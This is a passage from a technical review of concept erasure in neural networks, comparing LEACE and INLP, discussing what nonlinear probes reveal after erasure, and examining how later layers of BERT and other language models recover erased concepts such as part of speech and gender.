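*MANCE* provides a fairer comparison because it uses the same vectors and the same kind of probe for both erasers. The researchers measured the leakage after each round of INLP. They also limited how much an eraser could lower accuracy on a second task, such as predicting occupations when gender is the erased concept. Of the rounds within that limit, they reported the one that brought the probe closest to the majority baseline. The table shows the results with a limit of 10 percentage points, which all the settings here met.

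| Model | Concept | Majority baseline | After LEACE | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sycophancy | 55.1% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gender | 53.9% | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety | 51.0% | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Sycophancy | 55.1% | 92.0% | 55.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | 53.9% | 85.1% | 83.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Safety | 51.0% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gender | 53.9% | 85.7% | 78.7% |
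| Qwen2.5-3B | Safety | 51.0% | 71.8% | 73.3% |

For sycophancy in Llama and Mistral, INLP removed almost everything that the probe could recover after LEACE. For gender it helped by 2 to 7 points, and for safety it made no consistent difference. Averaged over all models and concepts, the probe scored 13.6 points above the baseline after INLP and 18.6 points above it after LEACE.

Even this comparison slightly favours INLP, because it uses the best score from several INLP rounds, while LEACE produces one set of vectors and has only one score. The researchers measured each round's leakage on the test examples, so the best round's score can be partly due to luck.

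Allowing a larger drop in performance on the second task hardly reduced INLP's leakage. The average was 14.1 points when the drop was limited to 1 point, and half a point lower when the limit was 10. One reason may be that INLP stops once its linear probes fail, so a looser limit doesn't necessarily lead to more rounds.

A further test in the same paper suggests why INLP works for sycophancy but not for gender. After LEACE, the researchers applied the CovMatch step, which removes two covariance directions. This lowered the recovery of sycophancy from 92.0% to the baseline of 55.1% in Mistral-7B, and from 69.3% to 56.3% on average over all the models. The recovery of gender fell less, from 85.1% to 81.5% in Mistral-7B and from 74.3% to 68.7% on average.

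The probe thus seems to have detected sycophancy mainly from a difference in spread along very few directions. INLP can remove such directions if its successive linear probes happen to give them weight. The paper's statement that linear erasure methods already "solved" sycophancy fits INLP on Llama and Mistral, but LEACE alone left sycophancy easier to recover in those two models than either of the other concepts.

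Gender seems to be spread over many more directions, in which case erasing one dimension removes little information about gender. In the earlier example, where the coordinates are independent and have variance 1 in one class and 1.2 in the other, removing 100 of the 768 coordinates lowers the best possible accuracy only from 96% to 95%, and removing 300 lowers it to 92%.

Real vectors can behave similarly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* optimised a projection against nonlinear recovery and removed 518 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a nonlinear probe could still predict gender from the biographies' vectors with 88.2% accuracy. INLP chooses the directions it removes using only linear probes, so it is less likely to find the ones that a nonlinear probe uses.

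Simai and colleagues also use INLP as a baseline on the biographies and tweets, and track the trade-off between hiding the concept and keeping task information. On BERT's biography vectors, they found that INLP and the other older methods either lost much more occupation accuracy than the new method or left considerably more gender information.

### Probe strength and training data

Two of these studies probe for gender in Bias in Bios, with very different results. After LEACE, the probe in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reached 98.6% on BERT's vectors. In the table of language models, the best gender score is 88.9%, and most are below 75%. The probes were not equally strong, so this gap doesn't show that BERT encodes gender in a more nonlinear way than newer models do.

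| | BERT study | Language-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Training biographies | about 260,000 | 7,200 |
| Gradient steps | up to about 10,000 | up to 200 |
| Dimensions of the vectors | 768 | 896 to 5,376 |
| Accuracy after LEACE | 98.6% | 53.9% to 88.9% in the eleven models above |

The probe for BERT had about 36 times as many examples and could take about 50 times as many steps. The increase in description length after LEACE means that erased gender takes more data to learn, which suggests that a small study would underestimate what a larger one could recover. The two studies also differ in model and layer, so their results do not show how much of the gap comes from the probe.

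One result in *MANCE* shows that its probe could miss information. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the score after LEACE was 53.9%, exactly the majority baseline. After the researchers removed the two further covariance directions from the same vectors, the score rose to 60.6%. By the data-processing inequality, removing directions cannot add information about gender, so the vectors after LEACE must have contained at least as much information as the second probe found, and the first probe failed to learn it.

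This casts doubt on the other scores that equal the baseline exactly, including those for sycophancy in the Qwen models. A probe that gives every input the same answer gets exactly this score. It may do so because the vectors contain no information about the concept that it could learn to use, or because its training stopped too soon. Stopping too soon is plausible because the researchers ended training if the validation result did not improve for three checks in a row. For its own eraser, the paper uses a stronger probe with 512 hidden units and 800 training steps. Applying that probe to the LEACE vectors would be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart.

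The choice of kernel or depth should also matter, but these comparisons do not isolate its effect because each paper measures leakage with a single MLP design. A probe with a quadratic kernel would miss a concept like the one in the cube example, and it has many weights to learn. There are 295,296 distinct squares and pairwise products in 768 dimensions, more than the number of training biographies in the BERT study, and about 14.5 million in 5,376 dimensions. Strong regularisation can make such a probe usable, but 7,200 examples would still be too few to determine which of these products matter.

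An MLP with one hidden layer avoids computing every product, and with enough units it can also approximate higher-order functions. It must find useful directions by gradient descent, which is easy when the concept's classes differ in spread along one or two high-variance directions but takes more examples and steps when the signal consists of small differences in hundreds of directions. A low score from a small MLP is therefore most informative when the same MLP, trained on the same amount of data, succeeds on another concept known to be hidden in a comparable way.

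## What a successful nonlinear probe shows

If a nonlinear probe predicts an erased concept on held-out data, the erased vectors carry information about the concept. This alone doesn't mean that the erasure failed. The probe may rely on a correlated property that the vectors are supposed to keep, and the network may never use the information that the probe uses. A failed probe proves even less, because another probe might have succeeded.

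### From a successful probe to a failed erasure

The case against linear erasure rests on four claims, each meant to follow from the one before:

1. A nonlinear probe predicts the concept from erased vectors on held-out data, with better accuracy than the majority baseline.
2. The erased vectors carry information about the concept.
3. A nonlinear reader, such as another classifier or the network's next layers, could use this information.
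4. The erasure failed.

In experiments, nonlinear probes have recovered many concepts after linear erasure. For example, a probe still predicted gender from BERT's vectors for biographies with 98.6% accuracy after LEACE. This shows that at least one nonlinear model can use the information, but the probe was trained on concept labels, and a network's later layers usually aren't. Whether the erasure failed also depends on what the vectors are supposed to reveal.

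### Learning the task or reading the vectors

A flexible probe might learn the task by itself instead of finding a feature that the network computed. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this *control task*, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

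The table shows their results for ELMo, an earlier language model than BERT.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was barely better than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammatical information.

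The accuracy still proves that the vectors and the tags are statistically dependent. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(\tilde{X}; Z) \ge H(Z) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Z \mid \tilde{X})\big]$$

The last term is the probe's cross-entropy, which the experimenter estimates on held-out data. If the vectors were independent of the concept, no probe of any size could have a lower expected cross-entropy than the best constant guess. The random tags also fit this rule, because ELMo's vectors identify the word and the same words occur in the training and test data, so the vectors carry information about the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. If each biography instead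 had its own random label, memorising the training labels would not help with new biographies.

But dependence is a weak finding. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves. The same reasoning applies after linear erasure. For a binary concept, LEACE removes one direction, so two biographies get the same erased vector only if their original vectors differed only along that direction, which should almost never happen. At unlimited precision, the erased vectors therefore keep practically all the information about gender in the text, and we can conclude this without training a probe.

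A successful nonlinear probe adds evidence that the information is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues call for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction, which depends on more than the number of layers in a probe. Description length is one possible measure, and by that measure LEACE made gender in the biographies harder to extract.

### Guessing gender from profession

Suppose half the people in a dataset are nurses, 90% of them women, and half are surgeons, 90% of them men. Women and men are equally common, so the majority baseline for gender is 50%. But anyone who knows a person's profession can guess their gender with 90% accuracy.

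If profession predicts gender with 90% accuracy, then gender can be guessed at least that accurately from any representation that fully keeps profession. A nonlinear probe that scores 90% on the erased vectors may therefore be using only profession information, so the right baseline for its score is 90%, not the 50% expected from random guessing.

This happens with real vectors too. In its chest X-ray test, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube, then measured how well probes detected a collapsed lung. A linear probe's AUROC fell by 0.176, but an MLP's fell by only 0.021. The MLP's scores for collapsed lungs also separated images with a tube from those without, with an AUROC of 0.880, although it had not been trained to detect tubes.

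The paper gives a formula for the best AUROC that the task label alone can achieve. For a binary task label $W$ and a binary concept $Z$, this *imputation ceiling* is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|P(W=1 \mid Z=1) - P(W=1 \mid Z=0)\big|$$

The ceiling is $0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.9$ in the example with nurses and surgeons, and 0.886 for the X-rays. If the erased vectors contain no information about the concept beyond what the task label provides, no probe's true AUROC can exceed the ceiling. A score clearly above it shows that the vectors contain information about the concept that the task label does not provide.

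A score below the ceiling doesn't show whether a probe uses gender information directly or infers gender from profession. Suppose the erased vectors contain only a noisy copy of gender, which is right for 80% of women and 80% of men in each profession. A probe that uses this copy scores 80%, below the 90% it could get from profession, even though it uses gender information directly. Accuracy within one profession would not show this, because guessing "woman" for every nurse is already right 90% of the time. AUROC within each profession would show it, because it would be 0.8, compared with 0.5 for chance.

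The X-ray results show the same pattern. The best attack on the LEACE-erased vectors had an AUROC of 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. The vectors would have passed a check against the ceiling alone, even though they still contained information about which patients had a tube.

Correlated labels also explain little of the recovery from face photographs. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one as the task and the other as the erased concept, the average AUROC within task classes after LEACE was 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image network. LEACE left at least 91.5% of the original margin above chance.

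Occupation alone also cannot explain the 98.6% score for gender in the biographies. Professors make up about 30% of that dataset. If even 5% of professors were of the less common gender in that group, guessing gender from occupation would be wrong for about 1.5% of all biographies, more than the probe's 1.4% error rate. Scores near 74%, the average for gender across thirteen language models, are harder to interpret, because occupation could account for part of them.

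### Probes that mix a concept with other features

A linear probe may use profession to predict gender even when another feature predicts gender perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained long enough.

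A small example shows how it happens. The four kinds of people in the table are equally common.

| Person | Gender feature | Profession feature | After one INLP projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, profession A | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Woman, profession B | 3 | −1 | (2, −2) |
| Man, profession B | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Man, profession A | −3 | 1 | (−2, 2) |

Gender and profession are independent here, and the sign of the gender feature always gives the right answer. A probe that uses only this feature has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two features with equal weight is also always right, but has a larger margin of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Margin-maximising training therefore produces the second probe.

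INLP then removes the direction of this sum, and the last column shows the results. Half the women and half the men are still easy to tell apart, so some gender information remains. The projection also damages the profession feature. A classifier that reads only that feature drops from 100% accuracy to 75%, because it is now at chance for half the people. An experimenter using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on gender. LEACE avoids the damage in this example because the average woman and the average man differ only in the gender feature.

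Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in trained language models. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". They first trained a classifier on examples with the same negation label, so that it had no reason to use negation, and then applied INLP to its vectors. The classifier's accuracy fell to random guessing at every level of correlation they tested between the task and the concept except zero, where it held up.

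Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy, because it can make the classifier more sensitive to the concept. In a test with synthetic text, the researchers changed the concept directly in the input and observed the classifier's response. When the task and concept labels agreed for 80% of examples, and INLP had run just long enough for task accuracy to drop, changing the concept moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the erasure.

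Another experiment used adversarial removal, which trains the network against a probe that tries to predict the concept. The probe's final accuracy was close to what the task label alone would allow. Successful removal would produce that accuracy, but failed removal can too. On examples where negation and contradiction did not occur together, the network still behaved differently from a classifier that did not use negation.

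These results concern methods that use a trained probe to select what to remove. They show that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features represent the concept, and that a drop in task accuracy after INLP is weak evidence that the network used the concept. They do not weaken the claim that a successful held-out probe proves dependence.

### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

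A network can contain information that it does not use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. *LEACE* reports a similar mismatch in BERT. Linear probes decoded part of speech best from earlier layers, but erasing it from one layer at a time had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11.

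Nonlinear probes can also detect remnants too faint to be of much use. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied networks whose training had suppressed a feature. Linear probes were near chance, but a probe built from many small decision trees had an AUROC of about 0.72. Adding random noise equal to 10% of the vectors' typical size before suppression reduced this to about 0.50. The same noise had little effect on the feature before it was suppressed, lowering the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.915. The noise was a stress test and does not imitate anything that normally happens inside a network, but the result shows that a successful probe may depend on very small differences.

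*LEACE* gives a more general reason to discount nonlinear recovery. It cites interpretability research in which networks encode features along linear directions, and suggests that nonlinear methods may therefore be unnecessary for erasing concepts from deep networks. This is plausible because a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix. If that multiplication extracts the concept from a few directions, removing them removes what the layer uses. Nonlinear traces may remain, but perhaps no later layer has learned to decode them.

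Concept scrubbing gives this argument some support. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models, then measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased with LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
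| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

The models clearly depend on linear information about part of speech, but a large loss does not show that they make no use of the nonlinear remainder. Both Pythia models in the table also did worse than the 2.66 bits per byte that a predictor would achieve from word-fragment frequencies alone, without context. The edit must therefore have disrupted more than the models' information about part of speech.

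Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. A *bilinear* probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their vectors through a weight matrix, was right 89.0% of the time, and an MLP with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time. They concluded that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear function. However, the MLP did just as well on a control task with randomly assigned answers, so part of its advantage may come from memorisation.

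A network can store a concept both linearly and nonlinearly, for example in the products that ReLU layers create. The argument from linear features therefore also assumes that later layers cannot use these products. That assumption is false for at least one network, DINOv2, which made an erased concept linearly readable again within two layers.

If someone publishes erased vectors, a successful nonlinear probe shows that recipients could train a classifier to recover the erased concept, whether or not the original network uses it.

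### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that this probe, with this much data, did not recover the concept. The inequality from Pimentel and colleagues gives a lower bound on the information the vectors contain about the concept. If the probe does no better than a constant guess, the lower bound is zero or less, a bound that holds for any vectors.

Simai and colleagues tested several kinds of probe on the vectors from their own nonlinear eraser. On one set of tweets, the majority baseline for dialect was 50.1%. A four-layer MLP reached 52.9%, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel reached 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training vectors, reached 57.3%. With the MLP alone, they would have measured a leak of less than 3 points instead of more than 7. On another set of tweets, with a baseline of 63.1%, the MLP did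 best at 64.1%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier fell below the baseline.

All of these probes would fail on some encodings. Suppose 50 coordinates are each positive or negative at random, and the concept is whether the number of negative ones is even. Any 49 of the signs give no information about the concept, so a probe trained by gradient descent gets almost no signal, although someone who knows the rule can read the concept perfectly. *LEACE* raises an even harder case, in which the vectors contain the concept in encrypted form and decoding it is computationally infeasible without the key. A later layer could use either encoding only if its weights implemented the matching decoder, and a probe's failure on the erased vectors does not rule that out.

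## Recovery by later layers of a trained network

The later layers of a trained network can make a linearly erased concept linearly readable again without retraining. After an edit removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers recovered most of it. Later layers may recover the concept from the edited vectors or receive it along a path that the edit missed. If the network's output barely changes after an edit, that does not show that the concept has returned.

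### Three routes by which a concept returns

BERT and most other language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each position in the text. Each block computes an update and adds it to these vectors. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. The addition forms a *skip connection* because it carries the old vector past the block unchanged. Within a block, *attention* brings in information from other positions, and an MLP then processes each position separately.

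Suppose an experimenter erases gender from BERT's vector for "nurse" in the sentence "The nurse said she was tired". Gender can return to that vector in three ways:

- *Decoding the remainder.* The edited vector still holds gender in nonlinear form, such as a difference in spread, and a later MLP turns this into a difference between class means.
- *An unedited path.* Attention copies gender from the vector for "she", which the experimenter left alone.
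- *Recomputation.* Later blocks infer gender from another feature that the edit spared, such as the person's first name.

Decoding and recomputation both use information that the eraser left in the edited vectors. They overlap, because a vector that still encodes the name "Nancy" also encodes gender in a form that a nonlinear function can read. In practice, recovery counts as recomputation if the later blocks would have computed the concept from another feature, such as the name, even without the edit.

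### How to tell the routes apart

Let $x_k$ stand for the vectors at all positions before block $k$, and let $F_k$ be the update that the block computes. If the experimenter applies the eraser $r$ to the whole stream at every position, the next vectors are

$$x_{k+1} = r(x_k) + F_k(r(x_k))$$

The first term has equal class means, so any difference between the class means of $x_{k+1}$ must come from the second term. Such a difference means that block $k$ wrote the concept back. The block received only edited vectors, so it cannot have used an unedited path. In BERT, a nonlinear normalisation step follows each addition and could also contribute.

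This suggests a test in four steps:

1. Edit the whole stream at every position of one layer, and check that a newly trained linear probe at that layer stays near the majority baseline on held-out text.
2. Train a new linear probe at every later layer. Compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the unedited network and one on a network that has lost the same number of random directions.
3. Repeat the test with an edit at only one position. Any additional recovery points to an unedited path.
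4. Hold the suspected other feature constant. For part of speech, this could mean testing only on occurrences of "run", which is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.

If the probe in the last step can't separate the nouns from the verbs, the network was probably recomputing part of speech from the word's identity. If the probe can separate them, the experimenter can block attention to other positions after the edit. If later layers still recover part of speech, the information must come from the edited vector at that position. Otherwise, the recovery relied on the surrounding words.

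### Probing BERT's later layers

Elazar and colleagues ran a similar test in their work on amnesic probing. They used INLP to erase a property at one layer of BERT, ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and trained a new probe at each of those layers.

When the words were visible in the input, BERT recovered coarse part-of-speech tags well after they were erased at an early layer. Erasing the tags at one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points, while erasing them in the second part of the network lowered it by 16.57 to 46.39 points. Probes on the unedited network scored above 80% at every layer, so the later probes must still have reached at least 67% after an early edit, compared with a majority baseline of 31.8%.

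An unedited path probably explains little of this recovery. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's special markers unedited, including the ones that open and separate sentences, but a few shared vectors are unlikely to supply every word's tag. Decoding and recomputation are more plausible explanations.

The results were very different when BERT saw a placeholder instead of the word and had to predict the word from context. After an edit at the second layer, probes at later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1%, barely above the baseline. Edits in the upper layers were easier to undo, the opposite of the pattern for visible words.

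Recomputation from the word's identity would explain part of this contrast. A visible word's vector identifies the word from the start, and most words have one usual part of speech, so later blocks can recover the part of speech from the word. A placeholder's vector doesn't identify a word in the early layers, but by the upper layers BERT has partly predicted the missing word, which also implies a part of speech. Recomputation doesn't explain why late edits were so hard to undo when the words were visible. INLP also removes many dimensions, so an early edit may have destroyed other features that BERT needs to predict the missing word.

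For named entities and phrase boundaries, later layers also had more trouble recovering the property after edits in the upper layers when the words were visible. With placeholders, there was no consistent trend. Elazar and colleagues sometimes even found higher probe accuracy in the layers after an edit. They see this as a reason for caution, because a probe can rely on arbitrary features that happen to correlate with the labels. They also leave open whether BERT uses the recovered information.

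Their measurements of word prediction fit the idea that later layers protect the output by recovering erased information. When the word to be predicted was visible in the input, erasing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points and few layers remained to undo the edit. But the early layers may simply hold part of speech in a form that this task doesn't need, since BERT can repeat a visible word without using its part of speech.

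### Why a small effect does not show recovery

Erasing part of speech with LEACE had little effect on BERT's word prediction before layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Erasing it with INLP had the largest effect at layer 6. The choice of eraser can therefore change which layer seems most important.

If erasing part of speech at an early layer has only a mild effect on word prediction, later layers may have recovered it. They may also never have needed it, or the edit may have missed a copy that they did use. Word prediction alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

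Erasing a concept at the end of the network can have only a small effect, even when no later layers can recover it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, replicated part of the original experiment with three erasers. Only a linear output map followed the edit, so no later block could restore the tags. Unedited BERT predicted visible words with 94.1% accuracy.

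| Concept | Eraser | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
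| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

LEACE lowered a linear probe's accuracy on the coarse tags from 92.0% to 25.9%, but word prediction fell by only about 4 points. Had the edit been at an early layer, the same small drop might have looked like evidence of recovery by later layers.

The replication also shows why the random control matters. INLP removed so many directions to erase the fine tags that removing random ones instead did even more damage, so the drop under INLP is not evidence that the model uses part of speech. LEACE lowered accuracy by 23 points, while removing random directions barely changed it. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct tags back to the vectors and trained the output step to use them, accuracy rose to 96.8%, so most of the damage came from the missing tags. These figures come from single runs.

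The average effect can also be much smaller than the effect on some words. In the original experiment with placeholders, erasing coarse part of speech from the final layer lowered overall accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns, but from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners, words such as "the" and "a". Predicted words such as "and" and "of" changed to "rotate" and "say".

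An edit can also have little effect because the information is redundant. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested Mamba-130M, a language model that processes text with a running state instead of attention, after fine-tuning it on two tasks, including telling whether a count is even or odd. On that task, when the model ran on a corrupted input, replacing a single late vector with the one from the clean input recovered 97.5% of the difference in output scores, so the vector was nearly sufficient for the answer. But removing the direction that a probe had found, or up to 32 directions of greatest variance, did not break the model's performance. The information must have been available in other directions, so the edit's small effect is not evidence that a later block had to restore it.

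### Recovery from edits at a single depth

Experiments on newer models also suggest that an edit at one layer is often incomplete, but none of them combines full linear erasure with new probes at every later layer.

The closest study is *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which tracks how a concept's direction rotates and then settles as a language model builds the concept over several layers, often at more than one depth. In 40 of 42 cases, the deepest of these sites was the single most effective place to remove the direction, but even there the edit never came close to suppressing the concept completely. In 37 cases, removing the direction at shallower sites changed how much was recoverable at the deepest one, so the concept at a late layer depends on several earlier stages. However, removing one direction does not guarantee equal class means, so some of what survived may have been linear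 information that the edit missed.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) gives a clearer example of recomputation. It studied merged networks, which combine the weights of separately trained models, and erased an interaction between the models' contributions from the activations at different depths. The table shows the size of this interaction at the end of the network, relative to its size without the erasure.

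| Depth of the edit | Relative size at the end |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.84 |

After the early edits, the component also had almost the same direction as the original. The paper attributes this to the separate contributions, which the edit left intact and which later layers could use to form the interaction again. Early edits barely affected the output, but edits between depths 20 and 25 changed it. These results resemble those for part of speech in BERT, but the erased component was not a labelled concept, and the paper measured recovery by the component's size and direction, not with a probe.

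Information can also return from other positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied how language models recover from corrupted words in their input. The researchers swapped vectors between runs of a 10-layer model to measure how much each position affected its output. At the first layer, the corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of the clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, most of the effect came from the clean positions. If erased concepts behave similarly, an edit that covers only some positions could fail even at an early layer.

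There is little direct evidence that a fixed network decodes the nonlinear information left after linear erasure. A reader's comment on the blog post *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents* describes a test on ESM-2, a protein sequence model. The reader first removed the difference between the class means of two protein shapes, helices and strands. A second edit, aimed at the classes' second moments, then lowered the probability of the correct amino acid by 2%. ESM-2 may therefore use differences in spread between the classes, but the second edit could also have damaged unrelated features, and the reader doesn't mention a random control.

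### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can restore an erased concept, one response is to erase it again at each layer, as concept scrubbing does. INLP is unsuitable for this because it removes so much at each layer that a transformer's output becomes gibberish.

The procedure works from the first layer to the last:

1. Compute the vectors that enter the first block for a large sample of labelled text.
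2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their labels, and store the eraser.
3. Apply the eraser to the vectors immediately.
4. Run the block on the edited vectors to obtain the input for the next block.
5. Fit a new eraser to that input, and continue in the same way to the last block.

The stored erasers can then process new text in a single pass. For language models, Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on a different set of the same size. Another program supplied the part-of-speech labels.

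It would be quicker to fit all the erasers on the unedited network and then switch them on together, but this can fail because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Suppose the difference between the class means is $(2, 0)$ at the first layer, and the next block adds $(0, 1)$, so the difference at the second layer is $(2, 1)$. An eraser fitted there on the unedited network would remove the direction $(2, 1)$. Now suppose the first eraser removes the original difference, but the block still writes $(0, 1)$ by decoding or recomputation. Projecting out the wrong direction leaves

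$$(0,1) - \tfrac{1}{5}(2,1) = (-0.4,\ 0.8)$$

This is 89% as long as the difference the eraser should have removed. An eraser fitted after the first edit would remove $(0, 1)$ completely.

Belrose and colleagues also scrubbed part of speech with a second eraser, SAL (spectral attribute removal), which gives the same linear guarantee but does not adjust for correlations between features. The table shows the loss in bits per byte for five of their seven models.

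| Model | No edit | LEACE | SAL | Word-fragment frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions raised the loss of these models by at most 0.02, but the increase after scrubbing still doesn't measure precisely how much the models depend on part of speech. In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04, although both erasers remove all linear information about the tags. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL damages other useful features more, and that using it would have led them to overestimate how much part of speech matters.

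A block can still use the nonlinear remainder during scrubbing. If a block writes part of speech back in linear form, the next eraser removes it before the next block can read it. But the MLP inside a block can decode the remainder and immediately use it to change the prediction of the next word, because no eraser acts between these two steps.

### What the skip connection still carries

Because Belrose and colleagues scrubbed each block's input after normalisation, the block reads an erased copy, while the original vector continues along the skip connection. With $N$ for the normalisation, the update is

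$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell\big(r_\ell(N(x_\ell))\big)$$

Adding up the updates of all $L$ blocks gives the difference between the class means at the end of the network:

$$\Delta_L = \Delta_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \Delta F_\ell$$

$\Delta_0$ is the difference in the word vectors before any block has run, and $\Delta F_\ell$ is the difference that block $\ell$ writes. No eraser acts on $\Delta_0$, so the current word's part of speech can travel along the skip connections to the end of the network. Unless another eraser acts there, the final output step can read it directly.

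The scrubbed models may therefore still make some use of part of speech. The initial vector identifies the current word, and a linear output step can use it to predict which words tend to follow. After "the", for example, a noun is more likely than a verb. But this path doesn't combine the current word with earlier ones, and the blocks that normally do so receive only copies with part of speech erased.

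Because the skip connection carries $\Delta_0$, a linear probe on the residual stream could succeed after scrubbing even if every $\Delta F_\ell$ were zero. To detect recovery, the experimenter should train the probe on what each block adds to the stream, or could edit the stream itself so that the skip connection carries only erased vectors. With the edited stream, the only linear information in each new eraser's input would be what the previous block, or a normalisation step, had restored. The covariance between that input and the labels would then measure recovery layer by layer.

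### Self-repair without recovery of the concept

Research on *ablation*, which means removing a component of a network or replacing its output, offers another explanation for small effects. In *self-repair*, later components change in a way that reduces the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with missing parts.

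Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head's *direct effect* (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next word. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

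For example, if removing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the final score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes but was usually incomplete. It varied greatly between words, and for some, the correct word's score rose after the ablation.

Self-repair does not require later layers to recover anything. Before the output step, the network divides the final vector by a factor proportional to its length. Ablating a head often makes the vector shorter, so the division shrinks the remaining scores less. If this factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ afterwards, then, with no other change in later components,

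$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The final score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling makes up for 38% of the loss without restoring any of the head's information. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism could account for about 30% of self-repair.

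Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the rest comes from *counterweights*, units that already oppose the signal before anyone removes it. They tested four language models on whether a statement is true or false, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the true-or-false signal in one or two important neurons. In their notation, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal and $\lambda = 0$ is no signal. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the correct answer followed a straight line:

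$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

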